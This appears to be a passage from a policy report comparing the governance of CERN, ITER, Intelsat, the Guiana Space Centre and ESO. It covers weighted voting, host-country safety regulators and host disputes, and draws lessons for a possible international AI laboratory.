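CERN's members each have one vote but contribute very different amounts. Under CERN's published 2026 scale of contributions, Germany pays 20.44% (252 million Swiss francs), France 12.96%, Switzerland 3.77% and Estonia 0.17%. The two hosts, France and Switzerland, together pay almost 17% but have two of the 25 votes.

At CERN, most decisions need a simple majority of the members voting, or 13 if all 25 take part. The budget needs two-thirds of those voting. Under the rules of procedure in CERN (2023), some decisions need two-thirds of all members, or 17 votes, including appointing the director-general, starting a new programme and changing the scale of contributions. Nine members can block these decisions by voting against them or abstaining. Only admitting a new member and changing the convention require unanimity, so these are the main decisions that a host can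 stop alone.

The 17 members that pay least together provide 22.7% of contributions. In principle they could approve a new accelerator and leave the other eight to pay most of the cost. CERN reduces this risk with a second test in its Finance Committee, which advises the Council. Under the terms of reference in CERN (2022), the committee can recommend a budget only if the states in favour pay at least 70% of the contributions of those present, and at least 51% of all contributions. Germany and France together pay 33.4%, so they can block a recommendation. Germany and Italy can too, though their combined share exceeds 30% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The two hosts cannot block one without another large contributor. CERN explained in an earlier draft resolution that financial decisions should be "satisfactorily supported in terms of budgetary contributions".

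If the committee rejects a proposal twice, the Council may still vote on it, with one vote per state. The two bodies also count votes differently on routine business. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) needed the support of states paying 51% of contributions in the committee, but only a simple majority in the Council. A majority that overrode Germany on the budget would still want Germany's money, so the Council has good reason to negotiate first. But if Germany withheld its contributions for long, it would lose its vote, as any member does once it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined.

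### ITER's weighted votes

According to the European Commission, ITER's members use weighted votes only when they fail to reach consensus on a matter that does not require unanimity, such as the annual budget or a senior appointment.

During construction, a decision needs six of the nine votes. Euratom has three votes and its six partners have one each, so the partners can outvote Euratom only if all six agree. Euratom needs the support of one partner to block a decision and three to pass one.

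The Banzhaf index measures this kind of power by counting the combinations of members in which a particular member is decisive, meaning that the combination wins with that member and loses without it. Euratom needs at least three of its six partners to win. There are 20 ways to choose three partners, 15 ways to choose four and 6 ways to choose five, and in all 41 cases the decision fails if Euratom leaves. If all six partners are in favour, Euratom isn't decisive, because they can pass the decision without it.

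India is decisive in 11 cases: the 10 in which Euratom and exactly two other partners are also in favour, and the one in which all six partners unite against Euratom. Each of the other five partners is also decisive in 11 cases, and Euratom is decisive in 41, for a total of 107. Euratom therefore has 38% of the decisive positions and each partner has about 10%.

The voting rule changes when the machine starts operating. Euratom then has six votes, Japan and the United States three each, and China, India, South Korea and Russia two each. A decision needs 11 of the 20 votes, from at least four members. Euratom and Japan cannot block a decision together, because the other five members have the 11 votes needed to pass it. Euratom therefore needs two partners to block a decision, instead of one under the earlier rule.

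| Member | Construction: share of cost | Construction: share of votes | Construction: Banzhaf index | Operation: share of cost | Operation: share of votes | Operation: Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 45.5% | 33% | 38% | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Japan, United States (each) | 9.1% | 11% | 10% | 13% | 15% | 12% |
| China, India, South Korea, Russia (each) | 9.1% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 12% |

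Euratom has less voting power than its payments would suggest during both construction and operation, and the gap is wider during construction. Under the operating rule, a decision passes if Euratom and any three of the six partners support it, or if any five partners do without Euratom. The third vote that Japan and the United States each receive for paying more therefore gives them no more power than India has with two.

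The Banzhaf index treats every combination of members as equally likely, but governments tend to vote with their allies. If ITER's members split as they did over the choice of site in 2003, Europe, China and Russia would together have five votes under the construction rule, and Japan, the United States and South Korea would have three. India, which joined later, could then decide whether any European proposal passed, so its index of 10% would greatly understate its importance.

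### Intelsat and its American manager

Intelsat built and owned the first global system of communications satellites. Its 1964 founding agreement gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the investment (UK Treaty Series, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes a similar body for AI, negotiators estimated these shares from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 61.0%, Britain with 8.4%, and France and West Germany with 6.1% each. Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorized in 1962, cast the American votes.

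Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority of the votes, so Comsat could make them alone. On the Banzhaf index, Comsat had 100% of the power over these decisions and Britain had none, although Britain supplied 8.4% of the investment.

Under a stricter rule, fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, the type of satellite and large contracts, needed Comsat's votes plus at least 12.5 more. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so Comsat also needed some European support. But if the governing committee had not agreed within 60 days, the extra requirement for several of these decisions fell to 8.5 votes. Britain alone was a tenth of a vote short of that, while Canada, Australia and Japan together met it exactly. European governments could therefore delay a contract or a launch, but not stop it if those three countries sided with the United States. According to Forethought,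 the American negotiators had insisted on including the three as a counterweight to Europe.

The founders also protected the American majority against new members. Countries that joined later could together hold at most 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. Even if new members reached that cap, the United States would still have about 50.6%.

Comsat was the manager as well as the largest voter. It drafted the annual programmes and budgets, carried out design studies and recommended which type of satellite to build. It chose the contractors and signed the contracts in its own name, and needed the committee's approval only for those above $500,000. Other members could nominate technicians to help assess the designs, but the committee's selections needed Comsat's consent. A government that disliked Comsat's preferred satellite could vote against it, but would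 have had trouble producing a detailed alternative.

The other members accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. It required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the members aimed to have them in force a year later. The new treaty took effect only in February 1973, and the old rules continued until then, which suited the United States. Before it gave up control, the members chose the geostationary satellites it preferred, which was the technical decision it cared about most, and Intelsat achieved global coverage with them. These satellites stay above the same point on the equator, so they work with simpler ground stations.

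The permanent treaty, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), based votes on actual use of the satellites. It limited any one governor on the new board to 40% of the votes and divided any excess equally among the others. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. Therefore, 17 governors on a board of 20 could overrule the United States even if it had the full 40%. The United States now needed at least three allies to block a decision.

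The treaty also phased out Comsat's management over six years, under a contract that ended in February 1979. At first Intelsat had a secretary-general, who could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but not take part in them or supervise the company. A director-general had to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat for the rest of its contract. This gave Intelsat's own staff about two years to learn the work before they became responsible for it. Including the interim period, Comsat managed the system for more than 14 years.

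### Power that votes do not measure

Comsat's influence over the choice of satellite reflects a wider problem, which is that members can vote only on the options put to them. CERN's Council normally decides matters of substance on written proposals, which only the director-general, the Council's president or someone the Council has authorised can submit. A member that wants a paper must request it in writing at least a month before the meeting. The Council votes on a member's amendment to a proposal only if another member seconds it. At ITER, the director-general drafts the budget and the project plan and proposes candidates for senior posts. If the draft budget has no money for an outside safety review, a member that wants one must work out the cost and find support itself.

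The choice of director is especially important because the director controls drafting. ITER's members appoint their director unanimously, so Euratom has no more formal power over the choice than India does. At CERN, nine of the 25 members can block a candidate, and neither host can do so alone. CERN also appoints its director-general by secret ballot, which lets a small state oppose a host's favourite without offending the host. If no candidate has enough support, the Council can appoint an acting director. A minority therefore gains less by holding out, because the organisation can continue without giving in to it.

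A member can also lose a vote and still control something the organisation needs. If ITER's six other members outvoted Euratom and adopted a schedule that required a European component six months earlier, they would still depend on Euratom's agency to get it from the manufacturer. Intelsat's members paid in cash, so they had no components to withhold. But the American government had a monopoly on rockets that could launch the satellites, according to Forethought, and different voting rules would not have given Europe such a rocket.

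### Choosing a rule

The majority required to pass a decision can affect a host's power as much as its share of the votes. Suppose the host of an AI laboratory pays 40% of the budget and five partners pay 12% each, with votes in proportion to payments.

| Votes needed | Partners the host needs to pass a decision | Can the partners overrule the host? | Host's Banzhaf index | Each partner's index |
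|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | One | Yes, if all five agree | 75% | 5% |
| At least 60% | Two | Yes, if all five agree | 50% | 10% |
| At least two-thirds | Three | No | 35% | 13% |

Under a simple majority, a host with 40% of the votes holds 75% of the decisive positions. A two-thirds majority makes it harder for the host to push decisions through, but gives it a veto, because the partners have only 60% of the votes. ITER's construction rule is closest to the middle row, since it leaves the other members just enough votes to overrule Euratom if they are united. Founders can also set different majorities for different decisions, such as two-thirds to start training a more powerful model and a much smaller share to pause the training.

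If the host has to manage the laboratory at first, the founders could copy Intelsat's planned handover but should avoid its open-ended interim period. If the host's special powers expired on a fixed date, even without a new agreement, the host would have a reason to negotiate on time. Intelsat's fourteen years would also be far too long for an AI laboratory, because the host could make most of the important decisions before it gave up control.

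Small members have the most to gain from equal votes. Austria pays 2.1% of CERN's contributions but has the same vote as Germany. If the larger funders insist on weighted votes, a small member could ask that decisions also require the support of a minimum number of members, like the four that ITER requires during operation. It could also form a group with other small members. Intelsat allowed five or more small investors from the same region to share a governor however little they had invested, although it limited the number of such groups.

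A small member should work out which combinations of members can win a vote before it pays for extra votes. If the extra votes would never change the result, as with Japan's third vote at ITER, it would do better to bargain for the right to submit its own proposals or for a post on the staff that drafts them.

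## Giving the host's safety regulator power to stop work

A safety regulator with the legal power to stop work can hold up a project that every member of the council has approved. ITER's founders left that power with the host country's nuclear regulator. CERN works out radiation safety jointly with the regulators of its two hosts. The French space agency, CNES, holds the power at the Guiana Space Centre, Europe's launch base in South America, although the European Space Agency (ESA) agreed to pay for most of the base's upkeep.

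### ITER's duty to obey French law

Article 14 of the ITER Agreement binds the organisation to French safety and licensing law despite its immunities, which also limits its independence from the host state. The draft that the European Commission published bars the director-general and staff from taking instructions from any government, but "without prejudice to Article 14". The director-general would therefore have to obey the French nuclear regulator if it told him to stop welding, although he would have to refuse a French minister who told him which experiment to run.

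Council decisions on issues related to Article 14 need the consent of the host party, Euratom. Suppose the other six members wanted to save money by making the radiation shielding thinner. They have just enough votes to defeat Euratom on ordinary matters, but Euratom could block this decision because it affects compliance with French law. Euratom could not use the rule to impose a safety measure, because it would still need other members' votes, and its consent does not replace the regulator's approval. Almost any change to a nuclear machine affects safety and so could count as "related to" Article 14. The article names nobody to settle doubtful cases, so Euratom could claim a wider veto than the other members thought they had given it.

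A year after France licensed the ITER reactor in 2012, the nuclear safety regulator, ASN, added detailed conditions in *Décision no 2013-DC-0379 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 12 novembre 2013* (2013). (ASN became ASNR in 2025, when it merged with IRSN, which had supplied its technical experts.) ITER had to design the machine for 700 megawatts of fusion power lasting at least 100 seconds, and for up to a tonne of dust inside the vessel. ASN also set hold points, stages that work may not pass without its approval.

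| Step | Some of what ITER must show | If the regulator does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring the concrete that supports the reactor | The supports are strong enough | Work waits |
| Building the room for the neutral beam injectors, which heat the fuel | The room contains radioactive material even after an explosion in the vessel | Work waits |
| Assembling the reactor | Inspectors can find defects in the vessel, and ITER understands the risk of explosions | Work waits |
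| First experiment with hydrogen | The risks, the waste and the radioactive sources involved | ITER may go ahead after a year |
| Experiments with hydrogen and helium | The radiation dose expected at every workstation | Work waits |

If the regulator does not respond, most of these steps therefore cannot go ahead, but the first hydrogen experiment can, as it carries less risk because it produces no fusion power. ASN set the conditions before it had finished reviewing how ITER would withstand extreme events, a review it had ordered after the Fukushima accident. It explained that construction was already advancing and needed rules before the review was complete.

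### The refusal of January 2022

ITER applied on 1 February 2021 to start assembling the reactor, and ASN had a year to decide. ASN refused a week before the deadline, in its *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022). Most of its objections concerned the concrete slab under the reactor, the radiation maps and the welds.

The slab is 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and more than 1.5 metres thick, according to Perrier. When ASN allowed ITER to pour the part under the reactor in 2014, it asked ITER to prove, before installing any equipment, that the equipment would not overload the slab. By 2022 ITER had changed the design, which changed the weights, but had not updated its model of how the structure would behave. The slab had also come away from some of the bearings that protect the building from earthquakes, and ITER had not included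 this in the model either.

Radiation maps estimate how much radiation people would receive in each part of the site. ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its life than the limit in its design conditions, and ASN found that the maps did not properly account for how neutrons gradually make materials radioactive. ITER also had not finished designing the shielding. Thicker shielding would protect workers but add weight, making the problem with the slab harder. ASN expected that protecting workers and limiting weight might conflict, and asked ITER to explain how it would reconcile them.

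The first two sections of the vessel to reach the site did not match the dimensions in the design. ASN therefore doubted that ITER's planned methods for welding and inspecting them would work. It urged ITER to avoid any work on those sections that would be hard to reverse, so that ITER could still repair them.

ITER's public account was milder. Perrier wrote that ASN had requested "some further clarifications" and described the errors in the vessel sections as limited. But ASN had recommended a thorough design review, preferably with outside contributors, and wanted a finished design and a complete new application afterwards. A review of that size needed far more than three months, but ITER hoped to send all its answers by the end of April 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*.

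### How much delay the regulator caused

In February 2022 Perrier wrote that the refusal had not yet affected the schedule. This was plausible, because ITER needed two modules in the pit before it could weld anything. It had finished one, and the other needed several more months of work.

ITER lowered the first module into the pit that May, despite the refusal. Under the 2017 version of ASN's conditions, assembly begins when the first piece of the reactor goes into place, which seems to cover lowering a module. But ASN mentioned the lift in its report for 2022 without objecting, and ASNR now describes assembly of the vessel as the step that needs approval. In practice, the hold point has stopped the welding but not the lowering of modules.

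The longer delay came from defective parts. At the end of 2022, ITER announced faults in the vessel sections and corrosion in the thermal shields, which protect the very cold magnets from heat. According to ASN, these faults stopped work on the reactor in 2023. ITER removed the first module from the pit for repair and says it did not resume installing modules until April 2025.

Almost three years passed between those two installations, and the defects account for nearly all of that time. ASN's refusal could have delayed welding by a few months at most in the second half of 2022, before ITER found that it had to repair the modules anyway. The two causes overlap, since the misshapen sections were one of ASN's reasons for refusing. But ITER would have had to fix them under any regulator. According to ITER slides, its engineers later judged that welding the sections together in the pit would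 be too challenging.

The refusal may even have saved time. If ASN had agreed, ITER might have welded the first two sections together before discovering the corrosion, and then had to cut them apart to reach the shields.

ASN never released the hold point based on the 2021 application. ITER instead reorganised its research plan and proposed proving the machine's safety one phase at a time, because some of the data needed for later phases could come only from earlier experiments. It also proposed a new hold point after the first fusion experiments at low power. ASN considered this approach suitable for an experimental machine, but warned that ITER might make design choices in one phase that it could not justify in the next. The members would then have paid for a more powerful machine than they were allowed to use.

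ITER planned to apply again in 2026. It now intends to put all the modules in the pit before it starts welding the vessel, according to *Machine Assembly ITER Core*. If it applied in December 2026 and ASNR took another full year, welding could not start before December 2027. The wait might cause little or no delay, because ITER expects to place the last module during 2027 and engineers have other work to do before welding, such as connecting the magnets of neighbouring modules. If they finished that work before ASNR answered, the regulator would become the main cause of delay for the first time.

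### Correcting a rule made for fission plants

French regulators originally classified ITER's vacuum vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, a category that comes from fission reactors. In those reactors, high-pressure water puts the greatest load on the vessel, and the rules exist to stop the vessel from bursting. ITER's vessel has two steel walls with cooling water between them at 11 bar, about eleven times atmospheric pressure. But the largest forces on it are electromagnetic and arise when the plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, suddenly moves up or down.

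French law exempts certain equipment if pressure is not a significant factor in its design. ITER asked for this exemption in March 2025, and experts at the regulator, ASNR, checked its calculations in *Avis d'expertise n° 2025-00128 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025). ITER calculated that a severe plasma movement would deform the critical parts of the vessel 4.43 times as much as the design pressure of 18 bar. The experts objected that this was an exceptional event, whereas ITER's own guide called for a comparison with normal operation. When ITER used a milder plasma movement, the ratio fell to 2.7.

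The experts then asked for the stresses in the steel, because the largest deformations occurred only in small areas. In ordinary parts of the wall, the milder movement caused stresses of up to 50 megapascals, 2.5 times the roughly 20 caused by the pressure. At corners, openings and other irregular places, the figures were 100 and 50. The experts also noted that the law does not specify what kind of pressure it covers. If it included forces that act on the walls as pressure does, the rules could still apply to the vessel.

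ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026) granted the exemption in April 2026 and described the pressure forces as small compared with the electromagnetic ones. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) called them negligible, which is too strong because in some places they cause half as much stress as the electromagnetic forces. The exemption was a reasonable judgement, but another regulator could have refused it based on the same figures.

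ITER is still supervised under the new classification. It has a year to list the safety requirements for the vessel, which must be based on recognised technical standards. An accredited outside body must check manufacturing, installation and repairs, although ITER chooses and commissions that body. ITER must also set a limit on defects in the welds between sections that is strict enough to prevent a sudden break. ITER now proposes rules suited to its own machine and the regulator decides whether they are good enough, whereas the old classification required ITER to satisfy rules written for other machines.

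The correction came more than three years after Pietro Barabaschi, the director-general, had made it a priority, but only 13 months after the formal request. The environment ministry had the request for the first three of those months before passing it to ASNR. ITER and the regulator spent much of the earlier time in talks, and they probably share responsibility for that delay. By April 2026 manufacturers had built most of the vessel under the old rules, so the exemption will help mainly with welding and repairs.

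Other countries might have regulated the machine differently. Britain regulates fusion machines like any other use of radioactive materials outside the nuclear industry, according to Nuclear News, and the American regulator has proposed rules that do not depend on the type of technology. When ITER's members chose a site in 2005, they also accepted the host country's safety rules, which they had no power to change afterwards.

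### Shared oversight at CERN

CERN is not a nuclear installation under French law, so it does not need the kind of licence that ITER has. Until 2011 it had separate radiation agreements with France and Switzerland, and the same activity could come under different rules on each side of the border. In *Licensing procedure for LHC*, a presentation on CERN's Large Hadron Collider, Roy (2007) described the Swiss as "usually more pragmatic and less doctrinal" than the French.

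In November 2010, the three parties signed a single agreement that replaced the separate ones, and it took effect in September 2011 (official Swiss text, *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française*, 2010). The hosts' regulators, ASN and the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health, helped draft it.

Under the agreement, reproduced in CERN (2010), CERN writes its own radiation and safety rules. The regulators then certify in writing that these rules protect people as well as French and Swiss law would, taking into account CERN's operational needs. For example, CERN could protect workers with a different kind of barrier from the one in French regulations if it showed that the barrier was equally effective. ITER has no such general right, which is partly why it needed a formal exemption for its vessel.

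Both regulators may visit any part of the site where CERN uses ionising radiation. Each year they propose dates and subjects for the visits and agree on them with CERN at one of their three-way meetings, held at least twice a year. The regulators can arrange extra visits if needed. They write to CERN after each visit, and CERN must respond to their observations and requests. It must also report any significant accident or incident immediately.

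The agreement does not explicitly give either regulator the power to order a halt. But either host government may take "appropriate measures" for its country's security, which can include asking CERN to suspend operation. CERN could in theory refuse, although the broad security clauses in its host agreements would give the government other options. The hosts also issue permits for importing and exporting radioactive materials, and CERN relies on them to dispose of its radioactive waste, so they could make its work very difficult if it ignored a serious objection.

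Regulators control new facilities at CERN more closely than existing ones. CERN must submit an impact study and a preliminary safety file at the design stage, then a fuller file and operating rules before it starts the facility. The regulators must certify these documents, but the agreement does not expressly forbid CERN from starting the facility without certification. If CERN did so, the regulators would have to argue that it had breached the agreement, whereas ITER's regulator can rely on a written prohibition.

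At CERN, if the parties cannot settle a dispute, they take it to the Council's president and then, if necessary, to a single arbitrator. ITER can challenge a decision such as the one on its vessel only in France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État. CERN's arrangement is fairer to the other members, because a host's own court does not make the final ruling on its regulator's decisions.

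### A national space agency as safety police

The launch base at Kourou, in French Guiana, is on French territory. In a 1976 agreement with France, ESA accepted that CNES, the French space agency, would be responsible for the base's safety, security and management. France and ESA also agreed that France would pay one third of the cost of maintaining the base and ESA two thirds (Clerc, 2010, *Consequences of the French Space Law on Space Operations (FSOA)*). The current version of their agreement runs from 2023 to 2035.

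A French law of 2008 turned CNES's responsibility into a police power. The president of CNES polices the operation of the base on behalf of the state, according to a French government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. He is in charge of safety, which covers dangers such as explosions and falling debris. He also takes security measures to protect the site from intruders and attack, but does so under the authority of the prefect, the government's representative in French Guiana.

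The draft rules in CNES's *Order Regulating the Operation of Installations of the Guyana Space Center* (2024) let safety staff stop dangerous work at two stages. On the ground, operators must keep a deliberate break in any system that could cause a serious accident, for example by leaving the circuit to an igniter disconnected while people are nearby. They can remove the break only with the consent of a safety unit independent of the people running the operation. That unit belongs to the installation's operator, and inspectors authorised by CNES check that it does its job.

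CNES tracks the rocket in flight and can destroy it or shut down its engines if it leaves the area permitted before launch. It can also act earlier if the rocket can no longer reach a stable orbit and might endanger people below. Nobody has time to consult ESA's member states at that point, so the parties have to settle the criteria in advance.

CNES can also impose urgent measures on a space operator to protect people, property, health or the environment. The French government told the Assemblée nationale that such orders were extremely rare, and gave this as a reason to let only a few people issue them.

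| | ITER | CERN | Guiana Space Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop work | ASNR, by withholding approval | Either host government can ask CERN to suspend operation | CNES, and the safety units on the ground |
| On what evidence | ITER has not proved that the next step is safe | The government thinks its country's security requires it | A dangerous step lacks consent, or a rocket leaves its permitted area |
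| How fast | Up to a year to examine an application | No fixed time | Immediately during a flight |
| If nobody acts | Assembly stays blocked | Operation continues | A dangerous step on the ground stays blocked, but a flight continues |

ESA has some protection against a host that uses safety as an excuse to stop launches. When France renewed the agreement in 2008, it guaranteed that the launch base would be available for ESA's programmes, according to a bill published by the Sénat. If CNES stopped launches without a good reason, ESA could accuse France of breaking its promise.

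### Arguments for leaving safety to the host

The strongest argument for a host regulator is that it is independent of the people who want to finish the project. ASN refused ITER's application even though France wanted the reactor and Europe was paying nearly half of the construction cost. ITER's managers wanted to keep to their schedule, and when ASN inspected ITER in 2022, it found a lack of safety culture in how they handled some manufacturing faults. Former staff have alleged that ITER silenced people who raised such problems. An internal safety office would have found it much harder to refuse the application, because its head would have reported to the director-general.

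CNES is less independent than ASNR because it is a space agency as well as a regulator. Clerc, who headed its legal department, listed possible conflicts of interest. CNES owned shares in Arianespace, the company that sold the launches, helped it with quality control and let private firms use its test facilities. In 2009 CNES reviewed these activities and drew up criteria for which ones it could accept. Under the 2008 law, it can judge whether a rocket meets the safety rules but is not allowed to suggest how to fix one that doesn't. This restriction makes CNES more impartial but less useful, since it may know the solution better than anyone else.

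A large host also has an advantage in expertise. ASNR's experts noticed that ITER had compared the wrong loads and made it redo the calculation, which an inexperienced regulator might not have done. But ITER was the first machine of its kind for ASN too, as Perrier pointed out, and that inexperience probably contributed to the mistaken classification of the vessel. A small host country, or the host of an AI laboratory, would have even fewer specialists.

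Host regulation also gives responsibility to the country with the most to lose from an accident. France will have to dismantle ITER, and under its agreement with ESA it pays for most damage caused by launches from Kourou, but not for damage caused by ESA's own satellites or test launches. People living nearby have had less influence than this might suggest. ASN consulted the public for three weeks before it set ITER's conditions in 2013, and nobody commented.

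CNES's *French Space Operations Act* reports that the agency had delivered authorisations on time and that there had been no accidents in more than 100 space operations since 2010. The on-time authorisations are good evidence that a host regulator need not slow a project down. The safety record is weaker evidence, because serious accidents are rare under any competent regulator and CNES was assessing its own work.

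### Arguments against

ITER's history gives only modest support to the most common objection to host regulation, which is that it causes delay. The 2022 refusal caused a delay of a few months at most, and the vessel exemption took 13 months from the formal request. The greater danger is that a regulator has no reason to hurry, because it will get the blame for an accident but not for a late experiment. ITER's one-year limit helps with this, although a regulator can still end the year by asking for a new application, as ASN did.

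National bias is harder to detect, because a biased regulator would still give technical reasons. Comparing how a regulator treats foreign and domestic projects may help reveal it. ASN also supervises the Jules Horowitz Reactor, which the French atomic energy commission is building near ITER. It inspected that reactor four times in 2024 and ITER five times, which suggests similar scrutiny. In its report for 2023, ASN called the French project's handling of its main faults effective and satisfactory, a year after criticising how ITER handled similar problems.

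ASN may have been more lenient with a French operator it knew well, or the French operator may have done better. The published reports are not detailed enough to show which. The French project has also had difficulties, and its builder has asked to postpone the deadline for starting the reactor to October 2037. Nothing in ASN's objections to ITER appears designed to benefit France.

The risk of bias is still a good reason to limit a host regulator's powers, because broad powers could give one member the influence that immunity is meant to prevent. CERN's arrangement reduces this risk by requiring its rules to satisfy the regulators of two countries, and by not letting either country insist on its own regulations if CERN's are equally safe.

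ITER's experience best supports the complaint that a host's rules may not suit the facility. ITER built most of its vessel under rules intended for a different kind of machine, and it could not change them through its own Council. CNES can more easily keep the launch base's safety rules suited to the facility because it writes them itself. Its 2024 draft already covers rocket stages that land back at the base, and CNES's *Order regulating the operation of the facilities of the Guiana Space Centre* (2025) cites technical developments as the reason for updating the rules.

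Founders can keep a host regulator independent and still guard against slow decisions and unsuitable rules. They could combine ITER's binding hold points with CERN's test of equivalent protection, which would let the facility depart from the letter of the host's regulations if it protected people equally well. They could also let an arbitrator review a refusal, with work stopped until the arbitrator decided. Any time limit on decisions would have to suit the facility. A year is tolerable for a reactor that takes decades to build, but too long for an AI laboratory that might train several models in that time.

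## Preparing for disputes after the facility is built

When a safety regulator stops work, the operator can usually resume by fixing the problem. Disputes over money, land or politics can be harder to end, and they often begin after the funders have spent money they cannot recover. Vernon's theory of the obsolescing bargain predicts that a host will then ask for more. How much the host can get depends on what the organisation would lose by leaving.

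### The cost of leaving

An organisation will concede a demand if it would lose more by leaving. If it left, it would lose everything it cannot move, and its work would be delayed while it rebuilt elsewhere.

Suppose several governments have built a laboratory for €1 billion. They spent €600 million on buildings, tunnels and power lines, and €400 million on equipment that they could ship to another country. Moving would take three years, and each year would cost €100 million in salaries, storage and lost research. Leaving would therefore cost €900 million, so the laboratory would pay if the host demanded €200 million in new taxes, but would leave if the host demanded €1 billion.

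| Stage | Value that cannot move | Cost of delay | Cost of leaving | Response to a €200 million demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground cleared | €50 million | €100 million | €150 million | Leave |
| Construction finished | €600 million | €300 million | €900 million | Pay |
| Buildings half worn out | €300 million | €300 million | €600 million | Pay |

The host's leverage peaks when construction ends and then declines, because it depends on the buildings' remaining value rather than their original cost.

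The calculation gives the most a host could get from a single, final demand. If the laboratory expected the same €200 million demand every year, five payments would cost it €1 billion, which is more than the cost of leaving immediately. It might therefore refuse the first demand, even though paying once would cost less than leaving.

A host also loses if the facility closes, because local people lose jobs and the government loses whatever it invested in roads and buildings. A host with a reputation for changing the terms can also lose future facilities. Suppose the €200 million demand creates a one-in-five chance that the funders will build their next laboratory elsewhere, and that the host would have earned €1.5 billion from it. The expected loss is €300 million, so the demand is not worth making. But this risk deters only a government that hopes to host again, not a landowner or a judge,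 as the European Southern Observatory (ESO) found in Chile.

### What Chile asked of the observatory

ESO's members are European states, and Chile hosts its telescopes without being a member. The 1963 agreement between Chile and ESO gave ESO the same immunities as a United Nations commission in Santiago. According to ESO (1995), these immunities protect its property from interference by the government, the courts or the legislature. ESO did not reserve any observing time for Chilean astronomers.

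In December 1987 ESO's Council approved the Very Large Telescope (VLT), a group of four telescopes, each with a mirror 8.2 metres across. Two months later, when the probable site was Paranal, a mountain in northern Chile, the Chilean government asked for guaranteed observing time. ESO refused, according to Madsen's history of the observatory, *The Jewel on the Mountaintop*. It awarded time on scientific merit and did not guarantee time to its own members either.

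Chile got better offers as the project advanced. In November 1991 it formally asked ESO to revise the 1963 agreement. A June 1993 draft offered Chilean astronomers up to 5% of observing time on the VLT, which could rise to 8% if they submitted enough good proposals, according to ESO's *Supplementary and Modifying Agreement Regarding the 1963 Convention* (1993). The version negotiators initialled in November 1994 offered 10%. By then ESO had removed 300,000 cubic metres of rock from the summit and started on the foundations.

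This sequence fits the claim that hosts gain power once money is sunk, but Chile's request had also become easier to justify. Chile had returned to democracy in 1990, and its universities were training more astronomers. An American group of observatories already gave Chileans 10% of its observing time, and Spain received 20% at the observatories in the Canary Islands. Riccardo Giacconi, ESO's director-general from 1993, thought the Chilean astronomers' request was fair and argued for it in the Council. ESO also required half of the Chilean time on the VLT to go to projects that included astronomers from member states, so Chileans could use only 5% of the VLT's time on their own.

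The government, Chilean astronomers and members of Congress pressed for observing time, while ESO's local employees pressed for better working conditions. Like the British staff at JET, they earned less than their European colleagues. They wanted their staff association to become a trade union with the right to bargain collectively, and they took their case to Chilean political parties and petitioned the European Parliament. ESO eventually agreed to bring its rules for local staff into line with the principles of Chilean labour law, including collective bargaining. Putting this into practice took until the next director-general's term.

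### The land claim at Paranal

Chile's military government gave ESO 725 square kilometres around Paranal in 1988, on condition that it started building within five years. In 1993 the descendants of Juan José Latorre, a nineteenth-century admiral, sued the Chilean state and ESO. They claimed about 22 square kilometres of the land, including the peak.

A local judge stopped construction in March 1994, and another order let it resume 27 days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dispute Threatens Observatory Project in Chile* (1994). A halt cost about a million deutschmarks a month. In March 1995 Chile's Supreme Court upheld a new order to stop work. Two days later a court official arrived with police, cut the chain across the observatory's entrance and inspected the site. The order also provided for any further construction to be destroyed at ESO's expense, according to ESO's *Violation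 of International Law on Paranal* (1995).

Immunity gave ESO little practical protection. ESO appeared in court only to claim immunity, but the judge held that by appearing it had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Some politicians also argued that the immunity covered only ESO's original observatory at La Silla, although Chile had agreed in 1983 and 1984 to extend it to future sites.

The government supported ESO and appealed against the order, but the president said he could not defy the Supreme Court. Customs officials blocked equipment for Paranal, and the lower house of Congress asked the government to halt construction. The government may also have gained from this pressure. It did not start the lawsuit, but the lawsuit made ESO more anxious to sign the new agreement. In August 1994 ESO's Council complained of official statements that made recognition of its status at Paranal depend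 on completing that agreement, according to ESO (1994).

### Whether ESO could have left

ESO's main leverage was the threat to build the VLT somewhere else. It began testing sites in Namibia in August 1994. It also owned land at Vizcachas, a mountain near La Silla that had been the other finalist site. Moving there would have avoided the Latorre claim, but the same courts would have had jurisdiction.

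ESO had spent about $30 million, or roughly DM 50 million, at Paranal by August 1994. If a move had taken three years and each month had cost DM 1 million, the estimate for a halt in construction, the delay would have added DM 36 million. Leaving would have cost about DM 86 million in total, or 15% of the VLT's budget of DM 570 million. The true cost would probably have been higher, because the monthly estimate covers only the halt in construction, not the search for a new site or the lost research.

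In February 1995, ESO had committed about 70% of the budget, but the mirrors and the main parts of the first telescope were still in Europe. An organisation's total spending is therefore a poor guide to its host's leverage, because it includes equipment that has never entered the country.

The rule predicts what ESO did about observing time. A tenth of the VLT's construction budget is DM 57 million, which is less than the estimated cost of leaving, even if we ignore the time that Chileans had to share with Europeans. But the Latorre family's demand reached $130 million, or about DM 180 million, so ESO would have done better to leave than to pay it.

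In April 1995, Giacconi told staff that if ESO could not continue at Paranal, it could operate nowhere in Chile. This threat put more Chilean jobs and prestige at risk, but ESO would also lose more by carrying it out, because it had 15 telescopes at La Silla. The Council was more cautious and kept building at Paranal while a working group looked for places to put one or all of the VLT's telescopes, according to ESO (1995).

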